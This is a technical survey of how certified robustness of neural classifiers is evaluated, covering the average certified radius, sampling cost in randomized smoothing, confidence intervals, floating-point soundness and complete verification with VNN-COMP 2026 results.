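At a fixed σ, the constant classifier is unlikely to beat trained models on ACR. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.0 and 100,000 noisy copies per image, it has an ACR of 0.38, while ordinary Gaussian training reaches 0.534. To match the best model in the paper, at 0.844, it would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ copies per image. Raising σ is a much easier way to increase its ACR, because noise doesn't affect a classifier that ignores its input. At σ = 2.3, the constant classifier would score 0.88 with the usual 100,000 copies, higher than every trained model. These papers avoid the problem by grouping models by σ in their comparisons, but ACR can't be trusted to rank models across noise levels.

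The value of N can also affect rankings. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a dataset with two equally common classes, using σ = 1. One always gives the same answer, and the other classifies every image correctly with 90% of the votes. The last row below extends their example to the standard certification budget.

| Noisy copies per image (N) | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, 90% of votes on every image | Higher ACR |
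|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 | Constant |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 | 90% of votes |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 | Constant |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 | Constant |

The lead changes twice by N = 200, although the gaps at 100 and 200 are tiny and the calculation assumes exactly 90% of the votes on every image. The results are more damaging to ACR as the number of copies grows. A 90% share can never give a radius above 1.28, while a unanimous vote has no such limit, so ACR eventually ranks a classifier that is wrong on half the images above one that is right on all of them. Certified accuracy at radius zero would reveal the problem immediately, because it is 50% for the first classifier and 100% for the second.

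The argument most relevant to real models is that the radius rises steeply as p_A approaches 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 lifts the radius from about 2.3σ to 3.0σ, the same increase as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76. An image whose correct class gets less than half the votes adds nothing to ACR, so small improvements on it don't raise ACR. Zhai and colleagues had already found that this steepness made the gradients explode when they trained for a larger radius, so they capped the radius that their loss would reward.

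Whether the steepness is a fault depends on how useful the extra distance is, since p_A is only an intermediate quantity. Going from 2.3σ to 3.0σ adds the same distance as going from 0 to 0.7σ, and any average counts the two gains equally, but they are rarely equally useful. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition model with a high ACR that never learns some difficult faces. More protection for the faces it already handles well doesn't make up for that. The mean minimum distance has the same weakness.

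### Does ACR reward neglect of hard images?

Sun and colleagues argue that this bias has shaped the training methods. They call an image easy if its correct class gets more than half the votes and hard if it gets less. To roughly estimate how much each group affects training, they measured the average size of the gradient its images produce on the model's parameters. The table combines these measurements with their CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5.

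| Training method | ACR | Certified accuracy at 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | Easy gradient ÷ hard gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0.45 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% | 1.00 |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% | 0.78 |
| SmoothMix | 0.738 | 60.6% | 49.3% | 37.6% | 26.4% | 0.99 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 4.28 |
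| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% | not given |

Compared with Gaussian training, every method with a higher ACR classifies fewer unaltered images correctly and puts relatively more weight on easy images. The gradient evidence is uneven, though, because only CAT-RS puts clearly more weight on easy images than on hard ones, and Consistency has a higher ACR than SmoothAdv despite a lower ratio of easy-image to hard-image weight.

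The last row comes from an experiment meant to show that a model can reach a record ACR by concentrating on easy images. Sun and colleagues started with Gaussian training and made three changes:

1. After 60 or 70 of the 150 passes through the data, they permanently discarded the training images whose correct class got less than 40% or 50% of the votes, depending on σ. This removed 9% of the images at σ = 0.25, 20% at 0.5 and 42% at 1.0.
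2. They sampled the remaining images more often if their estimated radius was larger.
3. They replaced random noise with nearby noise of the same length that made the network fail, so that easy images still had something to teach it.

The resulting ACRs were 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at the three noise levels, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS, the best earlier method. Only the lead at the third noise level is clear, since over three repeat runs the method averaged 0.561 at σ = 0.25, slightly below CAT-RS, and 0.759 at σ = 0.5, slightly above it. On ImageNet, the method achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's gain over Gaussian training.

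This shows that training can discard a large part of the training set and still produce a high ACR. It is weaker evidence that discarding images does harm. At σ = 0.5, when discarding was the only change, certified accuracy at radius zero was almost the same as with Gaussian training (68.4% versus 68.7%), and it was higher at every larger radius tested. The large loss at small radii appeared only in the versions with adversarial noise. At σ = 1.0, where far more images were discarded, discarding alone lowered accuracy at radius zero from 51.5% to 46.8%.

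The broader claim that all the leading methods sacrifice hard images also has exceptions. On ImageNet with σ at 1.0, CAT-RS ties with Gaussian training at 43.6% at radius zero and beats it at all seven larger radii in the results. The comparison also depends on the baseline. In Zhai and colleagues' paper, MACER beats Gaussian training at radius zero by 81% to 75%. Sun and colleagues gave Gaussian training four noisy copies of each image, the usual number for newer methods, and it then beat MACER by 81.3% to 78.7%. Theirs seems the fairer test, but it means some of the apparent sacrifice comes from a stronger baseline.

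They also concede that the field has made real progress at large radii. In the table, certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 roughly triples between the first row and the last. One of their later papers, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), chooses a noise level separately for each image, and in one experiment it passes images to two specialist models. For large radii, the stronger specialist is a model from the ACR paper, which they describe as the best available at those radii. The method used to expose ACR's flaws is therefore also useful for images that can tolerate a lot of noise.

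### What to report instead

For fixed N and α, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. A user would first decide which radius matters and then look for the best model at that radius.

When N varies, they recommend publishing the distribution of p_A, measured with a large N. For each value p between 0.5 and 1, this gives the share of test images whose correct class gets at least p of the votes. Other researchers can then work out certified accuracy for their own budget without running the model again. For example, with σ = 1.0, α = 0.01 and only 100 copies, an image needs a p_A of about 0.81 to be certified at a radius of 0.5. Sun and colleagues' model has an expected certified accuracy of 31.6% in this case, because that is the share of test images with a p_A that high. With 100,000 copies, the expected certified accuracy is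 36.5%.

This is useful, but it doesn't settle which model is better. At a fixed σ and a large N, the distribution of p_A is the certified accuracy curve with a relabelled axis, because a radius r corresponds to p = Φ(r/σ). Sun and colleagues count one model as better only if it is ahead at every p from 0.5 upwards. By that rule, their model beats CAT-RS at σ = 0.25, and CAT-RS beats SmoothMix at σ = 0.5. But Gaussian training is always best between p = 0.5 and about 0.65, so no method beats it outright. At σ = 0.5, the model with the highest ACR is the worst below p = 0.75. The proposed replacement still has the crossing curves that were the reason for adopting ACR.

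Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023), in *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness*, raise an older objection that applies to any summary over a test set. Attackers may target individual inputs, so an average can hide a change in the risk to each one. They compared certification formulas input by input and found that the best formula depends on the vote shares. By taking the largest valid radius for each input from a set of formulas that included a new one of their own, they certified 9% more inputs at σ = 1. Neither ACR nor a single curve would show where those gains came from.

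Practice since the critique is mixed. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still treats ACR as an important quantity alongside certified accuracy. Jung and Szyller use average radii to compare normal images with their planted ones. That use is easier to defend because the model, σ and N stay the same and only the images differ. However, their CROWN-IBP averages have their own ceiling of 16/255, the largest radius they tested. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) picks its noise level by the area under the certified accuracy curve, which for a classifier equals ACR. Confusingly, it uses "ACR" to mean certified accuracy.

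Other papers report curves or medians. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* gives certified accuracy at each radius in its main results, and *CEAR* (2026) does the same at several noise levels. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) summarises one experiment by the share of images with any certificate, the median radius and certified accuracy at three radii.

A median still depends on N and σ. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies a language model used to detect attacks in network traffic, using 200 noisy copies per input (N = 200). For one model and dataset, the median radius is 0.456 at σ = 0.25, 0.913 at σ = 0.5 and 1.826 at σ = 1.0. Each is the largest radius that 200 copies can certify at that σ. At least half the inputs evidently got unanimous votes, and the median otherwise reflects only the test settings.

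### What a certificate guarantees about one input

All these measures are based on the assumption that a larger radius means more security. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, dispute this for deployed models. A certificate covers the region around the input the model received, and it contains no information about the true class. If the input is clean and the prediction is right, there are no adversarial examples within the radius. But if an attacker has already altered the input and the model is wrong, the certificate protects the wrong answer, and the smallest change that alters the prediction may correct it. They conclude that a certificate can't be used to determine whether an input has been attacked.

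Their example is a classifier that picks the same class 75% of the time, whatever the input. Given enough copies, every input gets a valid certified radius of about 0.67σ. Yet the classifier is usually wrong, and its certificates don't help in deciding when to trust it.

The problem also arises with deliberate attacks on real certified models. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes large but visually subtle changes that make such models mislabel an image and issue a large certificate for the wrong label. As the paper states, this doesn't invalidate the certificates, because the altered image is surrounded by images that get the same wrong label.

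The best reply is that a certificate still guarantees something useful if the attacker's budget is known. Suppose a model receives an image with a certified L2 radius of 0.5, and an attacker could have changed it by at most 0.3. The original image then lies inside the certified region, so the model would have given it the same answer. If the answer is wrong, it would have been wrong without the attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant against such an attacker. Their argument also doesn't undermine certified accuracy on a labelled test set, because that measure counts only correct predictions, and their constant classifier would score 10% on ten equally common classes.

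The reply holds only if the attacker stays within the assumed budget. An attacker who can change the image by 0.8 may have started from outside the region, and the certificate gives no way to detect this. Cullen and colleagues show how a guarantee also shrinks when the attacker uses a different norm. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers an L-infinity change of only about 2.3/255. Covering the standard 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74, and even the model with the highest ACR in Sun and colleagues' tests certifies only 23.1% of images at 1.75.

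Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is better than none, but they worry that words like "guarantee" will lead users to drop other defences, and that attackers who can see the certificates will learn where to search. They offer no study of how people who deploy these models interpret certificates to support their worry about users. For now, the cautious reading is that a certificate rules out a successful attack of a stated size and kind, but showing that the model's original prediction was correct requires separate evidence.

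## The cost of certifying by sampling

Under randomized smoothing, the size of a certificate depends partly on the amount of computation used to produce it. Each noisy copy requires another run of the network, so computation grows with the number of copies, called the certification budget N. A larger N gives a larger radius, but each extra copy adds less than the one before.

### The largest radius that N copies can certify

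The best possible result is a unanimous vote. If the true share of the top class is p, all N copies agree with probability p^N. For a small enough p, that would be a rarer accident than α, the allowed probability of error. The lower confidence bound is the value of p at which the two are equal:

p^N = α, so p = α^(1/N)

The largest radius that N copies can certify is therefore σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)). The table gives this maximum for α = 0.001, along with the radius for an input whose top class gets 90% of the votes.

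| N | Lower bound after a unanimous vote | Largest possible radius | Radius with 90% of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 0.76σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.11σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.23σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.26σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 1.28σ |

Each row takes ten times as much computation as the one above it. The first tenfold increase raises the ceiling by 0.96σ and the last by 0.54σ. For the input with 90% of the votes, 10,000 copies give 96% of the 1.28σ limit. Using more copies than that mostly helps inputs with nearly unanimous votes. Accepting more risk doesn't help much either, since raising α tenfold to 0.01 with 100,000 copies only lifts the ceiling from 3.81σ to 3.91σ.

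Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) call the sudden drops that this ceiling causes "certified accuracy waterfalls". More noise raises the ceiling without extra computation but makes the model less accurate. The standard formula assumes the same σ everywhere around the input, so it does not apply if only easy images get more noise. Súkeník and colleagues show that σ can vary only slightly. For a CIFAR-10 image with a p_A of 0.999, no certificate can cover a neighbouring image whose noise level is below 95.3% of the first image's. For ImageNet the limit is 99.4%.

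### From copies to hours

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 copies on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At that rate, the full test set of 10,000 images takes about 42 hours. For ImageNet, *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports about 110 seconds per image from the same experiments, or more than 1,500 hours on one card for 50,000 images.

Certifying recent models is still slow because the networks have grown. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports that certifying one ImageNet image with 10,000 copies takes 53 seconds for its own model and 80 seconds for earlier methods. At 53 seconds each, 50,000 images would take about a month.

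Published certification times are often rough. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports 200 seconds per ImageNet image for 50,000 copies, but also about one day for 1,000 images, which works out to about 86 seconds per image.

Researchers usually respond by certifying fewer images. Cohen and colleagues used only 500 from ImageNet. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 250, because its pipeline runs 20 denoising steps on each noisy copy before a large network classifies it. For a certified accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way with 250 images and more than 4 with 500. Testing two methods on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but with so few images, a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one method is better.

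A smoothed model usually needs far fewer copies to predict than to certify, because to predict it only has to find which class wins the vote, not measure the winner's share. *AdaptDel* (2025), which certifies text classifiers, uses 1,000 copies to predict and 4,000 to certify. For ImageNet, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses 50 to predict and 1,950 to certify.

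A developer who only wants to report certified accuracy runs certification once, on a test set. Prediction requires sampling for every input, because each prediction is a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Even with 50 copies, a smoothed model needs 50 times the computation of the same network without smoothing. A system that acts on the certificates, for example by rejecting inputs with a small certified radius, has to do both prediction and certification for every input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* notes that this is especially hard for edge devices, the small processors inside products like cameras, because they can't run many copies in parallel.

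### Spending fewer copies

The crudest way to save time is to cut N, the number of noisy copies, for every input. *Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) reports that on CIFAR-10, cutting N from 100,000 to 100 reduced the time per image from 11.5 seconds to 0.04. At σ = 0.5, it also reduced the average certified radius (ACR) from 0.524 to 0.275.

*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) chooses N separately for each input. A pilot sample of 1% of the full budget gives a rough range for p_A. A precomputed table then gives the smallest N that keeps the expected loss of radius below a chosen limit anywhere in that range. If the top class clearly can't win half the votes, the input gets no further copies.

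In the paper, certifying 500 ImageNet images with 100,000 copies each took 962 minutes. The table compares the paper's method at σ = 1.0 with a uniform cut in copies per image that takes the same time.

| Sampling | Minutes | Largest loss of radius | ACR | Certified accuracy at 0 | At 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-specific, limit 0.05 | 250 | 0.05 | 0.958 | 40.6% | 13.4% |
| Uniform cut | 250 | 0.35 | 0.917 | 41.0% | 0% |
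| Input-specific, limit 0.10 | 185 | 0.10 | 0.943 | 40.2% | 13.4% |
| Uniform cut | 186 | 0.43 | 0.903 | 41.0% | 0% |

A limit of 0.10 makes certification 5.2 times faster here and 4.5 times faster at σ = 0.5. The uniform cut certifies no images at a radius of 3.5 because it lowers the maximum certifiable radius for every image. But the input-specific method certifies slightly fewer images at small radii, since it gives the fewest copies to inputs with close votes. It therefore favours easy images, as does ACR, the measure on which it scores best. Limiting the loss to 5% of each radius avoids most of this problem. That version took 313 minutes and certified 41.2% of images at radius zero, with an ACR of 0.935.

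The published algorithm also has a statistical flaw. It counts the pilot copies again in the final vote, so the sample size depends partly on the votes being measured. An ordinary confidence interval requires a sample size that doesn't depend on the results. The effect is probably slight because the pilot is a small part of the total, and drawing a fresh sample after the pilot would remove it.

### Why stopping early breaks an ordinary interval

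An ordinary confidence interval with α = 0.001 has at most a 0.1% chance of error when it is calculated once, at a sample size fixed in advance. If someone keeps checking and stops as soon as the result looks good, each check adds another chance of error, so the overall chance can exceed 0.1%.

Suppose the top class's true share of the votes is exactly half, so the correct certified radius is zero. After ten copies, only a unanimous vote puts the lower bound above one half, which happens by chance with probability 1/1,024 (0.098%). If the vote isn't unanimous, a researcher might draw ten more copies and check again. At 20 copies, 18 votes are enough. The chance of a false certificate at either check is 0.112%, which is over the limit, and every further check raises it.

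Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that if 100,000 noisy copies of an input turn out to be too few, the researcher can't simply draw more and test again, because the first test has already used up all of α, the allowed probability of error.

One valid approach is to plan the checks and divide α among them. This works best when the user only needs to know whether an input is robust at one radius. With σ = 0.5 and a target radius of 0.5, p_A has to exceed 84.1%, and a single test can establish that with 40 unanimous votes. An input whose top class gets 60% of the votes is almost as easy to reject. Only inputs close to the threshold need a large sample. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of staged sampling and reports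 up to 55 times fewer copies. However, each input gets only a yes or no at the chosen radius, which isn't enough to calculate ACR or a full robustness curve.

Horváth and colleagues use some of the saved computation to average the outputs of several networks. Averaging can raise p_A itself, whereas extra copies can only bring the estimate closer to the true p_A. Groups of 3 to 10 networks had an ACR 5% to 21% higher than that of their best member. Each copy then takes several times as much computation, although a second shortcut reduces this by running the whole group only when the first few networks disagree.

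Voráček's alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability 1 − α. The user can check the interval at any time and keep sampling until the answer is clear. One version updates the interval only when the number of copies reaches a power of two. The update at 2^k copies is allowed an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)), and these probabilities never add up to more than α, however long the sampling continues. After a unanimous vote of 131,072 copies, the largest certifiable radius is 3.73σ, slightly below the 3.88σ from a single planned test.

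The saving from early stopping depends on what the method has to determine. Park and colleagues tested an early-stopping method, inspired by Voráček's, that estimates the radius itself and stops sampling when the estimate is precise enough. On CIFAR-10, it still used an average of 7,281 of 10,000 copies.

Voráček also improves the interval without more samples. N copies have only N + 1 possible vote counts, so the standard interval is usually wider than α requires. Adding a random number to the calculation removes the excess width. This helps most near the ceiling, but the same votes can then produce different radii.

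### Predicting the votes instead of counting them

All of these methods still count real votes, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the vote counts from the original image. They enter the predicted counts into the usual formula as if they had drawn 100,000 copies. Certification then takes about 20 milliseconds per image instead of 11.5 seconds, but producing the training data took 180 to 190 hours, so the surrogate saves time overall only after certifying nearly 60,000 images.

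The resulting radii are not guaranteed, because the confidence bound accounts for sampling error but not for a surrogate's prediction errors. Compared with real sampling, the surrogates overestimated the radius on 18.7% to 22.9% of test images, by an average of 27% to 37%. Bhardwaj and colleagues reply that a sampled radius is itself an underestimate, so a larger one may still be valid. But at σ = 0.5, the sampled radii of the overestimated images averaged about 0.77, and sampling with 100,000 copies underestimates a radius of that size by only about 1%. The vote shares therefore don't support most of the excess, although a particular network may happen to be robust that far.

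The average certified radius (ACR) hides the surrogates' overestimates. At σ = 0.5, the surrogates have an ACR of 0.483 to 0.494, compared with 0.524 for real sampling, because they underestimate the radius on even more images than they overestimate it.

Park and colleagues restore part of the guarantee by testing their surrogate on held-out images. They measure how far it overestimates the top class's share and subtract a fixed safety margin from every later prediction. Their certified accuracy at radius zero is within 0.84 percentage points of real sampling with 10,000 copies. However, their main comparison allows both methods a 25% probability of error, compared with the usual 0.1%. The surrogate requires less total computation than full sampling after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs. With the same safety check, Bhardwaj and colleagues' surrogate certified only 17.8% of CIFAR-100 images at radius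 zero, compared with 33.9% for Park and colleagues' surrogate.

Park and colleagues' guarantee also differs from that of ordinary smoothing, where the 0.1% risk applies to any input, including one an attacker has chosen. Their figure is an average over inputs like the held-out ones, so it may not hold for an attacker's image that doesn't resemble them.

Zargarbashi and colleagues deal with this by assuming only that the original image, before any attack, resembles the held-out ones. They run the full certificate on a few hundred clean images and use the results to set a confidence threshold. The system then approves an input if the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds the threshold. On average, at most 5% of inputs can both be approved and have their prediction changed by an attack within the radius.

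On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, their results with a ResNet-50 network were:

| Method | Network runs per image | Certified accuracy at 0.14 | At 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | 2,000 | 56.1% | 47.6% |
| One-copy check | 51 | 48.5% | 28.0% |

Fifty of the 51 runs are used to choose the label. The check loses little accuracy at the small radius but a lot at the larger one. A second version runs the full certificate whenever the quick check does not certify an image. At a radius of 0.14, this version takes an average of 829 runs and keeps every certified image, but it is only 2.4 times faster than full sampling. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses that can tolerate a few errors, such as auditing large datasets, and acknowledge that the error rate can exceed 5% for particular classes.

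Another way to reduce computation is to shrink the network by removing connections or storing its numbers less precisely. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, warn that this produces a different model, for which the old guarantees may not hold. The smaller network can still be certified, but only with new votes.

### Rounding errors and false certificates

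Even a correctly counted vote can produce a false certificate, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and computers round their results. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) demonstrates this with a classifier for a single pixel value x. It outputs "yes" if (x − a) + a equals x, where a is 210/255. In exact arithmetic the two sides are always equal. On a computer, rounding affects the last digits when noise is added to a, so noisy copies of a pass the test every time, while only 46% of noisy copies of 0 do.

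With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, smoothing certifies the answer "yes" within a radius of 1.26 around the point a. But the majority answer at the point 0, which is 0.82 away, is "no", so the certificate is wrong. Voráček and Hein apply the same construction to a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Their classifier has a certified L2 radius of 3 on 1,000 test images, yet each of those images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company could hide such a classifier inside a normal one to pass a robustness inspection on a known test set.

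Their repair rounds the noisy images to a fixed grid and draws the rounded values directly, using probabilities calculated to high precision. The table gives the time per image on a Tesla V100 card.

| Dataset and N | Standard | Repaired, same noise for all images | Repaired, new noise for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, 10,000 | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

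Reusing the noise means the repair takes little extra computation. Each certificate still has a 0.1% risk of error, but one unlucky draw can now affect many images. That is acceptable for a test set chosen in advance. In a deployed system, new noise is safer because an attacker who learned the reused noise could look for inputs on which that noise gives the wrong answer.

The repair changed certified accuracy by at most 0.4 points for the ordinary networks that Voráček and Hein tested. Rounding is therefore mainly a concern when someone has a reason to cheat, but the repair adds less than 1% extra time, so there is little reason to skip it on a test set.

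### What a fair report includes

A reader needs N, α and σ to calculate the ceiling and recognise a drop to zero as a limit of the test. They also need the hardware and time per image to judge how much computing the result took, and the number of images to judge its precision. Delattre and colleagues provide most of this in a few lines: 10,000 copies plus 100 to pick the candidate class, an α of 0.001, one A100 card, 500 ImageNet images and 1,000 from CIFAR-10. If N varies between inputs, the report should also give its average and the stopping rule. For a surrogate, it should state whether the error rate applies to every input or only on average.

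The abstention rate depends on the number of copies sampled as well as the model. With 100 copies and an α of 0.001, the candidate class needs at least 66 votes to get any certificate. With 100,000 copies, it needs about 50.5% of the votes. An input whose top class has a true share of 60% will therefore usually get an abstention with 100 copies and a certificate with 100,000. Leaving abstentions out of the total inflates accuracy. A model that abstains on 10% of images and classifies 90% of the rest correctly has an accuracy of 81%, not 90%.

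## The cost of proving robustness exactly

Unlike randomized smoothing, a complete verifier certifies the network's own prediction. Given enough time, it either proves that no change within the perturbation budget alters the prediction or finds a change that does. Its proofs have no sampling error, but they can take anywhere from a fraction of a second to an impractically long time.

The verifier has to bound the margin, here the score of the correct class minus that of a rival class. If the margin stays above zero for every allowed change and every rival class, the network is robust on that input.

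### Bounding a two-neuron network

Most complete verifiers target networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Take an invented network with one input x and two such neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(2x + 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x)

margin = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

The original input is x = 0, where the margin is 1.5. With a budget of 1, the attacker can choose any x from −1 to 1. Interval bound propagation pushes this range through the network one layer at a time:

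1. 2x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, so h₁ lies between 0 and 3.
2. x lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. h₂ lowers the margin, so the lower bound combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂: 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

A negative bound proves neither that the network is robust nor that it isn't. Here, no input produces the combination behind the bound, because h₁ is 0 only when x is −0.5 or less, and h₂ is 1 only when x is 1. The true lowest margin is 0.5.

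Interval bounds take only four matrix-vector products per layer, which is comparable to an ordinary prediction, according to *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020). On large networks without special training, however, the bounds get looser with each layer until they can't prove anything.

Tighter methods keep track of how each neuron depends on x. Over the allowed range, the straight line (x + 1)/2 never falls below h₂, and the line a(2x + 1) never rises above h₁ for any slope a between 0 and 1. Therefore

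margin ≥ a(2x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (2a − 0.5)x + a

With a = 0 or a = 1, the worst case is still −0.5. With a = 0.25, x drops out and the margin is at least 0.25, which proves robustness. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to optimize bounds of this kind, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

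### Branch and bound

If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem and bounds each part separately. In the example, h₂ switches on at x = 0, so that is a natural place to split. Interval bounds are then enough:

| Part | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split, x from −1 to 1 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 |
| h₂ off, x from −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
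| h₂ on, x from 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

The margin is positive in both halves, so the network is robust over the whole range. The general procedure, called branch and bound, works as follows:

1. Run a quick attack, and stop if it finds an adversarial example.
2. Calculate a lower bound on the margin, and stop if it is positive.
3. Otherwise, pick a neuron that could be either on or off, and create one subproblem for each state.
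4. Repeat for every subproblem until all of them have a proof or one contains an adversarial example.

Once every neuron in a subproblem is fixed as on or off, the network is linear there, and linear programming gives the exact minimum. This guarantees an answer eventually. But each undecided neuron can double the number of subproblems, so 20 can produce about a million and 40 over a trillion. Good bounds keep the number down by settling most subproblems early.

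Li and colleagues report that complete verifiers can handle networks with up to about 100,000 neurons within several minutes if training has made the network easy to verify. For other networks, they put the limit at about 10,000 neurons and six layers.

### Why no known method is always fast

Exact verification is NP-hard, which means that a method that was fast on every network would also give a fast way to solve a large family of difficult problems. One of these is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false values meets every condition in a list, where each condition looks like "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true".

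A small ReLU network can encode any such puzzle. Each input ranges from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 if the example condition fails and 0 if it holds. For each variable x, the term ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) rules out values between 0 and 1, because it is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all of these terms zero, and a verifier answers questions of this kind.

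It is easy to make a mistake when ruling out the in-between values. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) corrects a mistake in how an earlier hardness proof by Katz and colleagues handled them.

Even very simple networks are hard to verify. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves hardness for networks with just one layer, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves it for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. The difficulty comes from ReLU units switching on and off. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that without this switching, the problem reduces to linear programming, which has fast methods.

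Approximating the answer is also hard. Li and colleagues point out that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a certified radius that is at least a fixed fraction of the true one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

These worst-case results don't imply that verifying a particular image will take long, but they mean that every known complete verifier will be extremely slow on some networks. Researchers therefore set a time limit and record a timeout when the verifier reaches it.

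### Measuring the cost

The simplest measure is the time per instance, where an instance is one property of one network, such as robustness on one image at a given budget. This measure can show progress well when the instances stay the same. The ACAS Xu benchmark contains 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In VNN-COMP 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

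Average times are less reliable when some runs time out. Suppose two verifiers, E and F, each try ten images with a limit of 100 seconds per image. E solves five in 1 second each and times out on the rest. F solves the same five in 1 second each and the other five in 80 seconds each. Averaged over the images each one solved, E takes 1 second and F takes 40.5, even though F was just as fast on the first five and solved five more. Counting each timeout as 100 seconds gives 50.5 for E and 40.5 for F, but this still understates E's average time because its unfinished proofs would have taken longer than 100 seconds, by an unknown amount.

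It is therefore better to report the number of instances solved within the time limit, along with the timeout rate. Both depend on the limit. For example, E and F would tie at 60 seconds.

A cactus plot shows how many instances each verifier solves within every time limit up to the maximum. It sorts each verifier's solved instances from fastest to slowest and plots the running time against the number solved. E's curve would stop at five instances, while F's would jump to 80 seconds and continue to ten. Because the plot sorts each verifier's instances separately, it doesn't show whether two verifiers solved the same ones, and it doesn't separate proofs from counterexamples.

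Li and colleagues compare families of methods by the dataset with the largest inputs on which anyone has shown certification to be feasible at a radius of at least 1/255. By this standard, complete verification reaches CIFAR-10, several faster but looser bounding methods reach Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes), and randomized smoothing reaches ImageNet. The criterion sets no minimum number of images to certify and no time limit.

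A network's size can also be a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. But some of those properties let the attacker change only one pixel, so the result doesn't mean that complete verification works for ordinary attacks on ImageNet. Another benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five verifiers solved every instance.

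### How VNN-COMP 2026 scores verifiers

VNN-COMP is the annual competition for neural network verifiers. In 2026, the organizers ran every verifier on Amazon cloud machines and let each team choose among equally priced options with different processors. The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" earned nothing. For the second year running, there was no bonus for speed.

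For each benchmark, the organizers expressed each verifier's points as a percentage of the highest total, so the best verifier scored 100. Negative totals counted as zero. The table gives selected results from the main track.

| Verifier | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
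| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
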